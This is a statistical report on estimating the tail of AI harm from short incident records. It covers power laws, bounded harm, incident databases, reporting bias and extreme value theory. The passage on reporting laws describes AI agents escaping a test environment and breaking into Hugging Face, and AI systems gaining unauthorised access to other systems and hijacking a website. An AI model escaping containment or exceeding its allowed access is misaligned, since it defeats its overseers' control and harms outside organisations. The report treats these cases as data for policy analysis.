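# Estimating the Tail of AI Harm from Short and Changing Records

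## What the tail is and what it means for harm to be bounded

Tail estimation is the part of statistics that deals with events larger than any, or almost any, on record. Engineers use it to choose the height of a sea wall, and insurers use it to decide how much money to hold against a very bad year. In both trades, a few very large events cause much of the damage, and the records contain few examples of events that large.

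Harm from artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty. AI systems cause incidents ranging from a wrongly refused loan to a fatal car crash, and people disagree widely about how bad the worst one could be. The record of past incidents is short. Before asking what we can learn from it, we need to define "heavy-tailed" and "bounded," because each term has several meanings and people often switch between them when arguing about AI risk.

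### Frequency and severity

Frequency is the number of incidents in a period, N. Severity is the size of the harm done by one incident, X, in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars. Total harm over the period is then a sum of a random number of random amounts:

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Banks use this model for "operational" losses such as fraud and system failures, and *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (Shevchenko, 2010) sets out its assumptions. Severities are drawn independently from one distribution, and they don't depend on the number of incidents. Expected total harm is then expected frequency times mean severity, E[Z] = E[N] × E[X]. For example, if we expect ten incidents a year with a mean severity of $50,000, the expected total harm is $500,000 a year.

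It is doubtful that AI incidents are independent of one another. One model may serve millions of people, so one flaw can do harm in many places at once, and whoever keeps the record must decide whether to enter one incident or thousands. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, face a similar problem. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) points out that a reinsurer caps its liability on each contract but may hold many contracts on the same source of risk, so the combined loss can far exceed any single cap. It is safer to count all harm from one cause as one incident.

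A safety measure that halves the number of incidents also halves the expected total harm, provided mean severity is finite. Models fitted to real losses sometimes have infinite mean severity, and in those models the expected total stays infinite however rare the incidents become.

### Heavy and thin tails

The tail is the part of the severity distribution that covers the rare, largest incidents. The exceedance probability, P(X > x), is the probability that an incident's severity X is greater than x. The endpoint is the greatest severity an incident can have, or more exactly the smallest x at which P(X > x) = 0. If there is no such x, the endpoint is infinite.

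Statisticians classify a tail as heavy or thin by comparing it with the exponential distribution, whose probability of exceeding a given size falls by the same factor with every fixed increase in size. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential curve, meaning that for any positive μ, the ratio P(X > x) / e^(−μx) grows without bound as x increases. Otherwise the tail is thin. Wealth has a heavy tail and human height a thin one, which is why many people are ten times as rich as the average person but nobody is ten times as tall.

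The best-known heavy tail is the power law,

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for x ≥ θ,

where θ is the smallest loss the formula covers and α is the tail exponent. With α = 2, a tenfold larger loss is a hundred times rarer; with α = 1 it is only ten times rarer. So a smaller α means a heavier tail. (Many papers quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is α + 1. A published 2.4 may therefore mean an α of 1.4.) Between the exponential and the power law lies the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. It is heavy by the definition just given, although the shape parameter of extreme value theory, a stricter measure, puts it in the same class as the exponential.

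These differences hardly show in everyday losses. The table compares three distributions with the same median loss, $10,000.

| Probability that a loss exceeds | Exponential | Log-normal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 71% | 72% | 69% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $20,000 | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $10 million | 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 170,000 |

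*The logarithm of the log-normal loss has a standard deviation of 1.2. The power law is a version shifted to start at zero, (1 + x/24,142)^−2, so α = 2.*

Up to $20,000, the three distributions give probabilities within five percentage points of each other. At $10 million, a thousand times the median, the log-normal and power-law probabilities differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and the exponential probability is effectively zero. With a thousand incidents a year, the power law predicts a $10 million loss about every 170 years and the log-normal about every 230,000. If the exponential were wrong, a hundred recorded incidents would probably show it, since it predicts almost no losses above $100,000. The same hundred incidents would do little to distinguish the other two, because one predicts about three losses above $100,000 and the other about four.

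For a power law, the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. The log-normal has a finite mean and variance whatever its parameters. When α = 1, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are ten times rarer than losses between $1,000 and $10,000 but ten times larger, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Every further factor of ten adds that amount again, which makes the mean infinite. Dividing 1 by a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 produces a variable like this. The average of any actual list of these numbers is finite, but it never settles as the list grows, because sooner or later a new draw is large enough to pull it upwards.

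Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect examples of real losses that look like this. The estimates of α they cite run from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and from 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. In one study of banks' operational losses, α was estimated below 1 for six of eight business lines, though significantly so for only two. The examples show that technological losses can have such tails, but not how common those tails are, because Chen and Wang chose them to show that infinite-mean models have uses.

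Even when the mean is finite, a low α concentrates harm in very few events. For a power law with α = 1.1, the worst 1% of incidents account for about 66% of all harm, compared with under 6% for an exponential distribution.

### Three claims about limits

Chen and Wang accept the objection that nobody has infinite money to lose, but they still use models with infinite means because these fit many records better, and because cutting them off at some maximum can give results that are misleading or depend on where the cutoff is. The objection is also ambiguous, since someone who calls a harm "bounded" may be making any of three claims.

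In the weakest sense, harm is bounded if its severity has some finite maximum. This is trivially true for deaths, since no incident can kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive. Taleb and Cirillo explain that such a bound helps little when the true maximum is far above the largest loss on record, because the capped tail is then practically the same as an endless one over the range the record covers. An analyst may well estimate α below 1 and wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. A capped quantity always has a finite mean, but the average of the recorded losses is still a poor estimate of it.

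If deaths per incident follow a power law that starts at one death, with α = 0.7 and a cap of 8 billion, the median incident kills fewer than three people, but the mean is about 2,200 deaths. Only one incident in about 220 exceeds that mean, so a record of 100 incidents will more likely than not contain none so large, and its average will then fall well short of the true one. Lowering the cap to 8 million reduces the mean to about 270. The cap therefore largely determines the average harm, even though no ordinary record contains an incident anywhere near it. Taleb and Cirillo show how to calculate this "shadow mean" from the fitted tail, but the analyst has to supply the maximum from outside the data.

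A second claim is that the tail is thin. This concerns how fast the probabilities fall on the way up, and it is a separate matter from whether they ever reach zero. The exponential distribution is thin and has no endpoint. A truncated power law, one cut off at a maximum size, has an endpoint and behaves like a heavy tail over most of the distance to it. (Taken literally, the definition above makes every capped severity thin, because its exceedance probability is zero past the cap. But that is a fact about sizes that cannot occur. A dispute about whether AI harm is thin-tailed is only worth having about the sizes that can.)

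The strongest claim is that the endpoint, the largest possible incident, is low enough for society to absorb and learn from. The rest of this report calls this "bounded harm". Harm can be bounded in this sense even when the tail is heavy. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay about rare failures, gives the example of an insurer with a limit on every policy. The claims observed so far may follow a power law exactly, but the insurer's liability cannot exceed the sum of the limits. If it holds that much in reserve, claims cannot bankrupt it, however heavy their tail.

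How low a limit on harm must be is a value judgement that data cannot settle. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) separates "endurable" risks, which the people affected can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones, which annihilate them or cripple them permanently. He counts both world wars as endurable on the scale of humanity, but insists that endurable does not mean acceptable. Most governments would want the limit set far below a world war. Once the limit is set, whether the worst AI incident falls below it is a question of fact.

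### Why trial and error needs a bound

Societies have handled most technologies by trial and error, which depends on harm being bounded. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated hazards such as toxic chemicals and nuclear power, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) give the usual case for this method, which is that the initial uncertainties are so large that mistakes are inevitable, and people improve their decisions by noticing and correcting their mistakes. They also list the conditions that defeat it. An error may be catastrophic, or its effects irreversible. Evidence of the error may come too late; persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate. Or there may be too many hazards to watch, as with the more than sixty thousand chemicals then in commercial use. Trial and error therefore needs a bound on severity, but that bound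 is not enough, because late evidence or too many hazards can defeat the method even when each incident is small.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* models what goes wrong when losses have no upper bound. A fire insurer faces claims with an infinite mean. After each big fire it finds a way to prevent similar ones, and over some decades it eliminates 95% of fires, including the $5 million fires that used to happen about once a year and the $25 million fires that happened about once a decade. Its expected loss is still infinite, because the rarest fires have other causes that the repairs don't address, and the company now gets fewer warnings. Commenters objected that no real insurer could owe more than the value of everything it covers, and that a cap of, for example, $10 billion would leave this one profitable. The author largely conceded the point about magnitudes, with an exception for existential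 risk. The repairs therefore barely matter without a cap, but a low cap makes them worthwhile and lets the company survive to make more.

Large technology companies release programs full of bugs and fix them as they surface, which works because almost no single bug is ruinous. In high-frequency trading, a single bug can ruin a firm. Knight Capital was the largest high-frequency trader in US equities when, on 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment ran for about 45 minutes and destroyed the company. Everyone else could withstand the loss, so a claim that some harm is bounded should always specify for whom.

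An existential catastrophe would leave no one in a position to learn from it, so Bostrom concludes that the approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Defenders of trial and error reply that if the slightest chance of irreversible disaster outweighs everything else, no new technology can be allowed, and society also loses the small errors that would have alerted it to larger ones. Their argument assumes that the worst case is tolerable, and it is strong where that is true.

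AI policy already relies on the assumption. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* commits the company to "iterative deployment", releasing systems step by step and learning from each how to make the next one safe. It also describes failures ranging up to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and allows that some future models may need secure testing or restricted release instead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning preparing in advance to limit harm and recover from it. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cites the precedent of computer security, where worms did billions of dollars of damage and defenders adapted with better patching and testing, without restricting access to computers.

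Resilience can help bound harm, since it lowers the worst case and raises how much loss a society can absorb. But the precedent comes from losses that society did absorb, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hold that AI risk has no useful reference class of past events from which to calculate probabilities. They argue more from how attacks and defences work than from any estimate of the tail. The statistical question is whether a record of past AI incidents could support their case by establishing that the worst incident still to come is small enough for society to survive and learn from.

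## What the records of AI harm contain and what they leave out

To estimate a tail, an analyst needs to know the size of each recorded incident and which incidents the record is likely to be missing. Researchers studying AI harm mostly use three public collections. Two consist largely of events that reached the news, and the third rates the entries in one of those two.

### The main public records

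The AI Incident Database catalogues harms and near-harms involving AI. Members of the public and subject experts submit reports, and all the reports about one event are grouped as a single incident. The database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, according to a copy archived for *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). By mid-September, the highest incident number was 1697 and the highest report number was almost 8,000.

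Entries range from very small to very large, but each adds one to the count. In Incident 1695, an AI transcription tool wrote a false claim of drug use in one Australian patient's medical notes. In Incident 149, the property company Zillow's algorithm for buying and selling homes failed, which cost the company about $304 million.

The boundary between one incident and the next is also not obvious. Two entries listed in September 2026 describe police officers, one in California and one in Kansas, who used the same company's licence-plate readers to track women they knew. The database lists two incidents because there were two offenders. An analyst who groups harm by common cause might count them as one, since both officers had access to the same kind of system and nothing stopped them. The Kansas story dates from October 2022, which shows that an event can take almost four years to enter the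 database. The most recent years in any copy are therefore probably the least complete.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that doesn't rely on submissions. Software scans the news for articles about AI harm and groups those that describe the same event. The OECD calls an event an incident if it led to harm and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. By contrast, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two databases that have found the same events may therefore differ in length because they define an incident differently.

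The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to process the reports and rate the harm done by each incident in 13 categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, according to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. The scale leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs.

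These collections reflect what journalists write about and what volunteers submit. According to MIT's overview of the ratings, about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database were caused intentionally, and the largest group is the work of malicious actors, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Only 2% happened before the AI system was deployed, even though some of the most serious known failures of the period occurred inside AI companies during testing. The databases also don't record how much people used each system, which an analyst would need to turn incident counts into rates.

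### Why severity levels are not sizes

The tracker's ratings are the nearest thing to a severity measurement that covers the whole database. They are unsuitable for fitting a tail because they only give an order. Level 4 is worse than level 3, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. The levels also aren't comparable across categories. Simon Mylius, who developed the rating tool, says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that each scale measures relative severity within its own category.

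*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed a June 2026 copy of the ratings, which covered 1,498 incidents in the ten categories the tracker then had. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and 10 were at level 5, so at most 332 were above level 1. We can try to estimate a tail exponent, α, from these counts by assuming that level 2 starts at a loss of $10,000. If level 5 starts at $100,000, a tenfold increase in size makes losses about 33 times rarer, and α is about 1.5. If level 5 starts at $10 million, the same drop is spread over a thousandfold increase, and α is about 0.5. The same ratings can therefore give a finite or an infinite mean loss, depending on where level 5 is assumed to start.

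Mylius says that the scale has quantifiable criteria, so an analyst who knew the real boundaries for deaths or dollars could treat each level as a range of sizes and fit a distribution to the counts. The top level, level 5, would still be a problem because it has no upper boundary. Suppose it contains ten incidents. If α is 2 above the level's lower boundary, each incident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being more than a hundred times larger than that boundary. If α is 0.5, the chance is 1 in 10, and we should expect one of the ten to be that large. The record would be ten incidents at level 5 in both cases, with no information about how far the tail extends beyond the boundary. An analyst who treated the scores as sizes could mistake the top of the scale for a real endpoint.

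Even summaries designed for ordered ratings are easy to misread. Giudici and colleagues ranked the ten categories by two measures. The first rises as incidents move towards the higher levels, and for direct harm it puts malicious content first and environmental harm last. The second combines direct, indirect and inferred harm and measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels. It almost exactly reverses the order, with environmental harm first. The second measure is high whenever most incidents share a level, even the lowest. It would equal 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, and it is 0.461 for environmental harm because almost no incidents in the database did much environmental harm. This is a simpler explanation for the reversal than the one Giudici and colleagues give, which is that the second measure combines the three kinds of harm. They warn that a high value does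 not indicate greater severity, but they also suggest that the categories at the top may deserve a closer look.

The ratings also contain errors. In early spot checks, Mylius found that the tool's harm rating might differ from a human's by one or two levels for around 20% of incidents. The developers have since revised the tool, and MIT now describes its agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts. Errors matter most at the top of the scale. If the tool wrongly moved ten incidents up to level 5 for financial harm, the number there would double, whereas ten errors at level 1 would affect less than 1% of its 1,166 incidents.

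### Incidents that never reach a record

Nobody can count the incidents missing from every list, but we can compare one list with another. Chincholikar and Chawla compared the AI Incident Database with the filings that US companies must make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. They matched 307 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to companies listed in the United States, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the twelve months after the incident.

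Companies identified 4 of the 307 incidents in their filings. Another 3 appeared only through a related lawsuit or investigation, so the filings covered at most 7. For 278 of the others, the company discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms without mentioning the incident, and for the remaining 22 the researchers found nothing related. They also read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the unmentioned incidents and found no missed disclosures, so poor searching is unlikely to explain the result.

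The study does not show that companies broke the law, because they only have to disclose what matters to investors, and a chatbot's error may cost a company the size of Alphabet too little to matter. Two of the incidents that did appear in filings were expensive. One cost Zillow $304 million, and General Motors took a $478 million restructuring charge after it suspended its Cruise robotaxis. Company filings are a poor source for tail estimation, even for incidents that are already public.

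It would be more useful to know whether worse incidents are more likely to be disclosed, but Chincholikar and Chawla found too few disclosures to tell. Companies or others had disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and 4 of 215 limited ones (1.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their test had only a 23% probability of detecting even a threefold difference.

The 307 incidents are a selection. Each had to attract enough attention to enter the database, involve an identifiable organisation, and involve a company that the researchers could match to a US listing. The researchers excluded 398 incidents linked only to individuals or generic actors and 243 that involved private companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three quarters of the incidents that remained. A failure that a company noticed and fixed without publicity would not be in the study.

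California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now require the developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three laws define in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The harm ranges from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

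OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents it was evaluating escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the company had to report the incident under these definitions, mainly because an incident with little financial damage and no injuries might not demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe. The news site Mission Local reported that a California official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". The site also reported that the law did not cover cases disclosed later, in which AI systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

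A threshold of $1 billion would also produce very little data. If α is 1 and a hundred AI incidents a year each cause more than $1 million in damage, only one every ten years, on average, will cause more than $1 billion. California may lower the threshold, since Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

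The European Union's threshold is much lower. Under its AI Act, an incident can count as serious if it causes one death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a review by the research institute GovAI. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned, so a report can reach a regulator without adding anything to the records that outside researchers use.

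More broadly, GovAI found that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and the companies that caused or suffered them, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. The developers had also failed to notice some incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI developers looked for similar events after OpenAI's disclosure and quickly found some at other companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The number of incidents in a record therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked for them.

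### What missing reports do to the exponent

A record with gaps can still give the right tail exponent. Whether it does depends on how the chance of being reported varies with the size of the incident. Call that chance r(x). If severity follows a power law, the density of incidents at size x is proportional to x^(−α−1), and the density of reported incidents is proportional to

r(x) × x^(−α−1).

In the simplest case r(x) is the same for every size. Suppose that 1,000 incidents a year cause losses above $10,000, that α is 1.5, and that one in ten is reported. The record contains about 100 incidents a year. One incident in a thousand exceeds $1 million, both among all incidents and among the reported ones, so the analyst will on average estimate α correctly, though less precisely than with the full list. But the analyst will underestimate the frequency by a factor of ten, expecting a loss above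 $1 million about once every ten years when one happens about once a year.

A strict reporting threshold also does not change the exponent, provided that every incident above it is reported, because the part of a power law above any given size is itself a power law with the same α. The threshold does leave the analyst with less data.

Trouble starts when the chance of being reported depends on size. Deaths and large losses make news and small ones usually don't, so it is natural to suppose that r(x) rises with x. If it rises as x^γ, the density of reported incidents is proportional to

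x^γ × x^(−α−1) = x^(−(α−γ)−1),

which is a power law with exponent α − γ. The analyst sees a heavier tail than the real one.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 incidents with losses above $10,000, the true α is 1.5. With γ at 0.5, a loss a hundred times larger is ten times as likely to be reported. If 1% of $10,000 losses are reported, then so are 10% of $1 million losses and all $100 million losses.

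| Loss greater than | Incidents that happened | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 1,500 |
| $100,000 | 3,162 | 150 |
| $1 million | 100 | 15 |
| $10 million | 3.2 | 1.5 |

*Expected numbers.*

Each tenfold increase in size makes real losses about 32 times rarer, but reported losses only ten times rarer. The analyst therefore estimates an α of 1 and concludes that the mean loss is infinite, when it is actually $30,000. The analyst also undercounts losses above $1 million, because the record contains only 15 of the 100, but overpredicts losses above $10 billion, where the fitted line gives 15 times as many as the true distribution.

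Since r(x) cannot exceed 100%, this distortion must stop at some size, which is $100 million in the example. Above that size, the record is complete and its exponent is correct. Seismologists use this fact when they discard all earthquakes below the size at which their instruments detect every one. An analyst of AI harm could likewise set the threshold u high enough for reporting to be complete. But in this example, we would expect ten such records to contain only one loss above $100 million between them, so a single record would usually contain no losses to fit.

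Large losses may also be more likely to go unreported. A company that has lost a lot of money, or has harmed a customer who could sue, has more reason to settle privately and require silence. In that case γ is negative and the tail looks thinner than it is. Suppose that 1,000 incidents a year cause losses above $10,000, with a true α of 0.8. Every $10,000 loss is reported, but only one in ten $1 million losses and one in a hundred $100 million losses, so γ is −0.5. The record then contains about 615 incidents a year, with an exponent of 1.3. From this record, an analyst would calculate a mean loss of about $43,000, when the true mean is infinite. The analyst would also expect a loss above $100 million about once in 260 years, when the true rate is about one every 19 months.

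This is the more dangerous error, because it makes a harm look bounded only because the worst cases were kept quiet. Raising the severity threshold doesn't help, since the most severe cases are the ones most often missing from the records.

None of the studies described here measures γ for AI incidents, and there is probably no single value. A fatal robotaxi crash is hard to keep out of the news, so records of physical harm may be skewed towards large events. Losses inside a bank or a software company are much easier to hide. An exponent fitted to a database that mixes the two could be too low for one kind of harm and too high for the other, which is a good reason to fit each kind separately.

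### What could correct the record

One correction for unrecorded incidents uses the overlap between two databases. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Similarly, if one database contains 400 incidents, another contains 300, and 120 are in both, the first contains 40% of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 400 / 0.4 = 1,000.

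The same comparison can give an estimate of γ. Suppose the first database contains 20% of the second's $10,000 losses and 60% of its $1 million losses. A loss 100 times larger is then three times as likely to be reported, so γ for the first database is log 3 / log 100, or about 0.24. Adding this to the exponent fitted to the first database would correct that exponent.

Both calculations assume that an incident's presence in one database does not affect its chance of being in the other. This is doubtful for the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, because both depend on the news. If another 1,000 incidents never reached the press, the two databases could overlap exactly as in the example, and the estimate would still be 1,000 when the true number was 2,000. An estimate of γ from news-based lists has the same weakness, because those lists do not show whether the press tends to miss small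 incidents or companies tend to hide large ones. Both calculations also require correctly matching the entries that describe the same event.

Company filings would make a better second list, because they don't depend on journalists. Chincholikar and Chawla's study measures what share of the database's incidents the filings identify. But because it started from the database, it has no count of the AI incidents that companies disclosed and the database lacks, and the total can't be calculated without that count. Someone would have to search the filings first and then check which of the disclosed incidents the database contains. Even then, the estimate would be very rough, because only four to seven incidents appear in both.

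If a law required a report of every incident above a modest size, the record would be complete above that size and the exponent would need no correction. Analysts could also use a few years of such data to learn what the voluntary databases had missed and, if reporting habits had stayed the same, to correct the older records. GovAI recommends extending the reporting rules to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data, and governments to try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

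All this assumes that companies notice their incidents and obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They also want reporting duties to extend to the other businesses involved in deploying AI, because developers cannot see what happens to models whose weights they have released for anyone to run. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says that California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

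Audits can check how complete a mandatory record is. Chincholikar and Chawla cite a 2011 study of American hospitals by David Classen and colleagues, in which reviewers searched patients' records for signs of harm instead of relying on staff to report it. Classen's team concluded that adverse events might be ten times as common as earlier measurements had indicated. An auditor could do the same with the logs of a random sample of AI deployments. This would show how many small incidents go unreported, but the sample would probably contain none of the very large ones, so it could correct the lower part of the distribution better than the tail.

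Insurance claims record losses in dollars and include losses that were settled privately. But an analyst who uses them has to assume that insured companies suffer the same kinds of losses as uninsured ones and claim for all of them. The contracts also remove both ends of the distribution. Losses below the deductible, the part the customer pays, produce no claim, and losses above the policy limit appear as payments of exactly the limit. With a $10 million limit, an $11 million loss and a $400 million loss both appear as $10 million, so an analyst who has only the payments will see no loss above that amount. An analyst who also knows the terms of each policy can enter these losses as "at least $10 million", which keeps the exponent from being biased.

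## Extreme value theory, step by step

Even if a record is complete and accurate, the next event may exceed its largest entry. Junike and Oesting (2025) point out in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* that if N events are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next draw exceeds them all with probability 1/(N + 1). After 99 incidents, the chance is 1 in 100 whether the tail is heavy or thin, but how far a new maximum is likely to exceed the old one depends on the tail. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates this, rests on two limit theorems.

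### The largest event in each block

The older theorem is about the maxima we get when we divide a long record into equal blocks, such as years, and keep only the largest event in each. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett described in 1928 how these maxima behave as the blocks grow, and Boris Gnedenko gave a more rigorous proof in 1943.

Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, compare the result to the central limit theorem. Averages of many independent draws approach a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution the draws come from. Maxima of many independent draws, once shifted and rescaled, approach a different family of curves, the generalized extreme value distribution:

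P(maximum ≤ x) ≈ exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ)}

The parameter μ sets the location of the curve, ψ sets its spread, and the shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. The maxima have to be rescaled because raw maxima keep climbing towards the endpoint as the blocks get longer. For some distributions, the rescaled maxima never settle into any pattern, but when they do, the pattern belongs to this family.

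*Extreme Values*, a draft textbook by Smith and Weissman, gives the example of the hottest day of each year in Kelowna, British Columbia, from 1984 to 2022. Of the 39 maxima, the one for 2021, 44.6°C, is more than five degrees above the next highest. Block maxima suit weather because stations have measured it every day for decades, but they waste data when the record is short. Ten years of AI incidents would yield only ten annual maxima, and the method would discard the second-worst incident of a bad year even if it was worse than anything in the other nine years.

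### Everything above a threshold

The second theorem uses every event above a threshold u, an approach known as "peaks over threshold". Balkema and de Haan (1974), in *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, framed the problem as one of survival: given that something has already lasted a very long time, how much longer will it last? Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, used the same idea to estimate the probability of future extreme observations. The answer is that as u rises, the excesses, meaning the amounts by which events overshoot u, approach the generalized Pareto distribution:

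P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ has the same unit as the harm, and ξ is the same number as in the first theorem. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The table gives the three cases, with examples from *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997).

| Shape parameter | Fitted tail | Endpoint of the fitted tail | Distributions in this class |
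|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Power law, with α = 1/ξ | None | Pareto, Cauchy, Student's t |
| ξ = 0 | Exponential | None | Exponential, normal, log-normal |
| ξ < 0 | Stops at a maximum | Finite | Uniform, beta |

When ξ is negative, the endpoint is

u + σ/|ξ|

With u and σ both at $1 million, the endpoint is $3 million when ξ is −0.5, $21 million when ξ is −0.05, and $101 million when ξ is −0.01. When ξ is zero, there is no endpoint. A small error in ξ therefore changes the endpoint most when ξ is close to zero.

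The formula also gives the level that, on average, one event in N exceeds. If p is the share of all recorded events that are above u, this level is

x_N = u + (σ/ξ) × [(Np)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ ln(Np) when ξ is zero. Engineers usually want a level per year instead. Smith and Weissman define the N-year return value as the level that the worst event of any one year has a 1/N chance of exceeding. At a steady 200 incidents a year, the level exceeded once in 20,000 incidents is roughly the 100-year value.

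### What the theorems assume

All the common continuous distributions meet Pickands's condition, so an analyst does not need to know which one the harm follows. But both theorems, in their standard form, assume independent draws from a single unchanging distribution, and their formulas are accurate only if the blocks are long enough or the threshold is high enough.

Independence often fails because one cause produces several entries in a record. Smith and Weissman describe 425 insurance claims made by a multinational oil company over 15 years, some of which came from the same event. Combining claims from the same event left 393, of which the largest made up 26% of the total cost and the ten largest 55%. Belzile and Davison found in simulations that ignoring dependence between successive events can badly bias the estimated return levels (*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*,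 2026). The usual remedy is to keep only the largest value in each cluster of dependent events.

When conditions vary over time, analysts often look for periods when conditions are roughly constant. Belzile and Davison, for example, studied daily rainfall in Padua using only July to September of each year. AI has no such recurring season, because the technology does not return to an earlier state.

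How high the threshold must be depends on the distribution. The log-normal losses compared with a power law earlier, whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1.2, have a ξ of zero in the limit, but their tail looks heavier at any threshold an analyst could use. The best-matching ξ is about 0.38 at the level that 5% of losses exceed, 0.32 at the 1% level, and still 0.20 at the one-in-a-million level. An analyst with a few thousand of these losses would probably report a power law with α near 3.

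A cap on harm can be just as hard to see. In the earlier example, deaths per incident follow a power law with α = 0.7, cut off at 8 billion. As the threshold approaches the cap, ξ tends to −1, because the distribution is nearly flat just below the cap. But at a threshold of a million deaths, the best-matching ξ is still 1.42, almost the same as the 1.43 of a power law with no cap, so a fit at that threshold would not reveal the cap.

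### Choosing a threshold and fitting the tail

McNeil works through the method for an insurer asked to cover the part of any Danish fire loss between 50 and 200 million kroner. The data contain 2,156 losses above 1 million kroner from 1980 to 1990, but only six in the insurer's range. A curve fitted to all the losses would mostly reflect the small ones and might fit the large ones poorly. So the analyst discards every loss below a threshold u and fits the generalized Pareto distribution to the rest.

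McNeil notes that the theory does not specify a value for u. If u is too low, ordinary events distort the estimate of the tail, and if it is too high, too few events remain to estimate it. Belzile and Davison suggest keeping at least about 20 events.

One check uses a convenient property of the generalized Pareto distribution. If it fits above u, it also fits above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and with a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The analyst can therefore repeat the fit at a series of thresholds and look for a range over which ξ stays roughly constant. Another check is to plot the average excess over each threshold, which should follow a straight line:

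average excess over v = [σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ)

The line slopes upwards for a heavy tail, is flat for an exponential tail, and slopes downwards for a tail with a finite endpoint. People over two metres tall exceed that height by only a little on average, whereas people with more than $1 billion exceed that amount by a lot. The second check works only if ξ is below 1, because otherwise the true average excess is infinite. Both plots are hard to read because neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so their estimates rise and fall together.

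Belzile and Davison review more than 40 methods of choosing u and conclude that none is entirely satisfactory. In most data, no sharp boundary separates ordinary events from extreme ones, so there is no correct threshold. They tried many of the methods on 3,311 rainfall totals from Padua, recorded over 139 years. Methods that fit the full generalized Pareto distribution gave thresholds from 14 to 53 mm, leaving 663 to 34 excesses, and estimates of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24. The estimates of the 100-year rainfall were much closer together, at 108 to 125 mm.

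That agreement is reassuring only because the record is longer than 100 years. For the 10,000-year rainfall, the fits with the lowest and highest ξ give about 210 mm and 400 mm.

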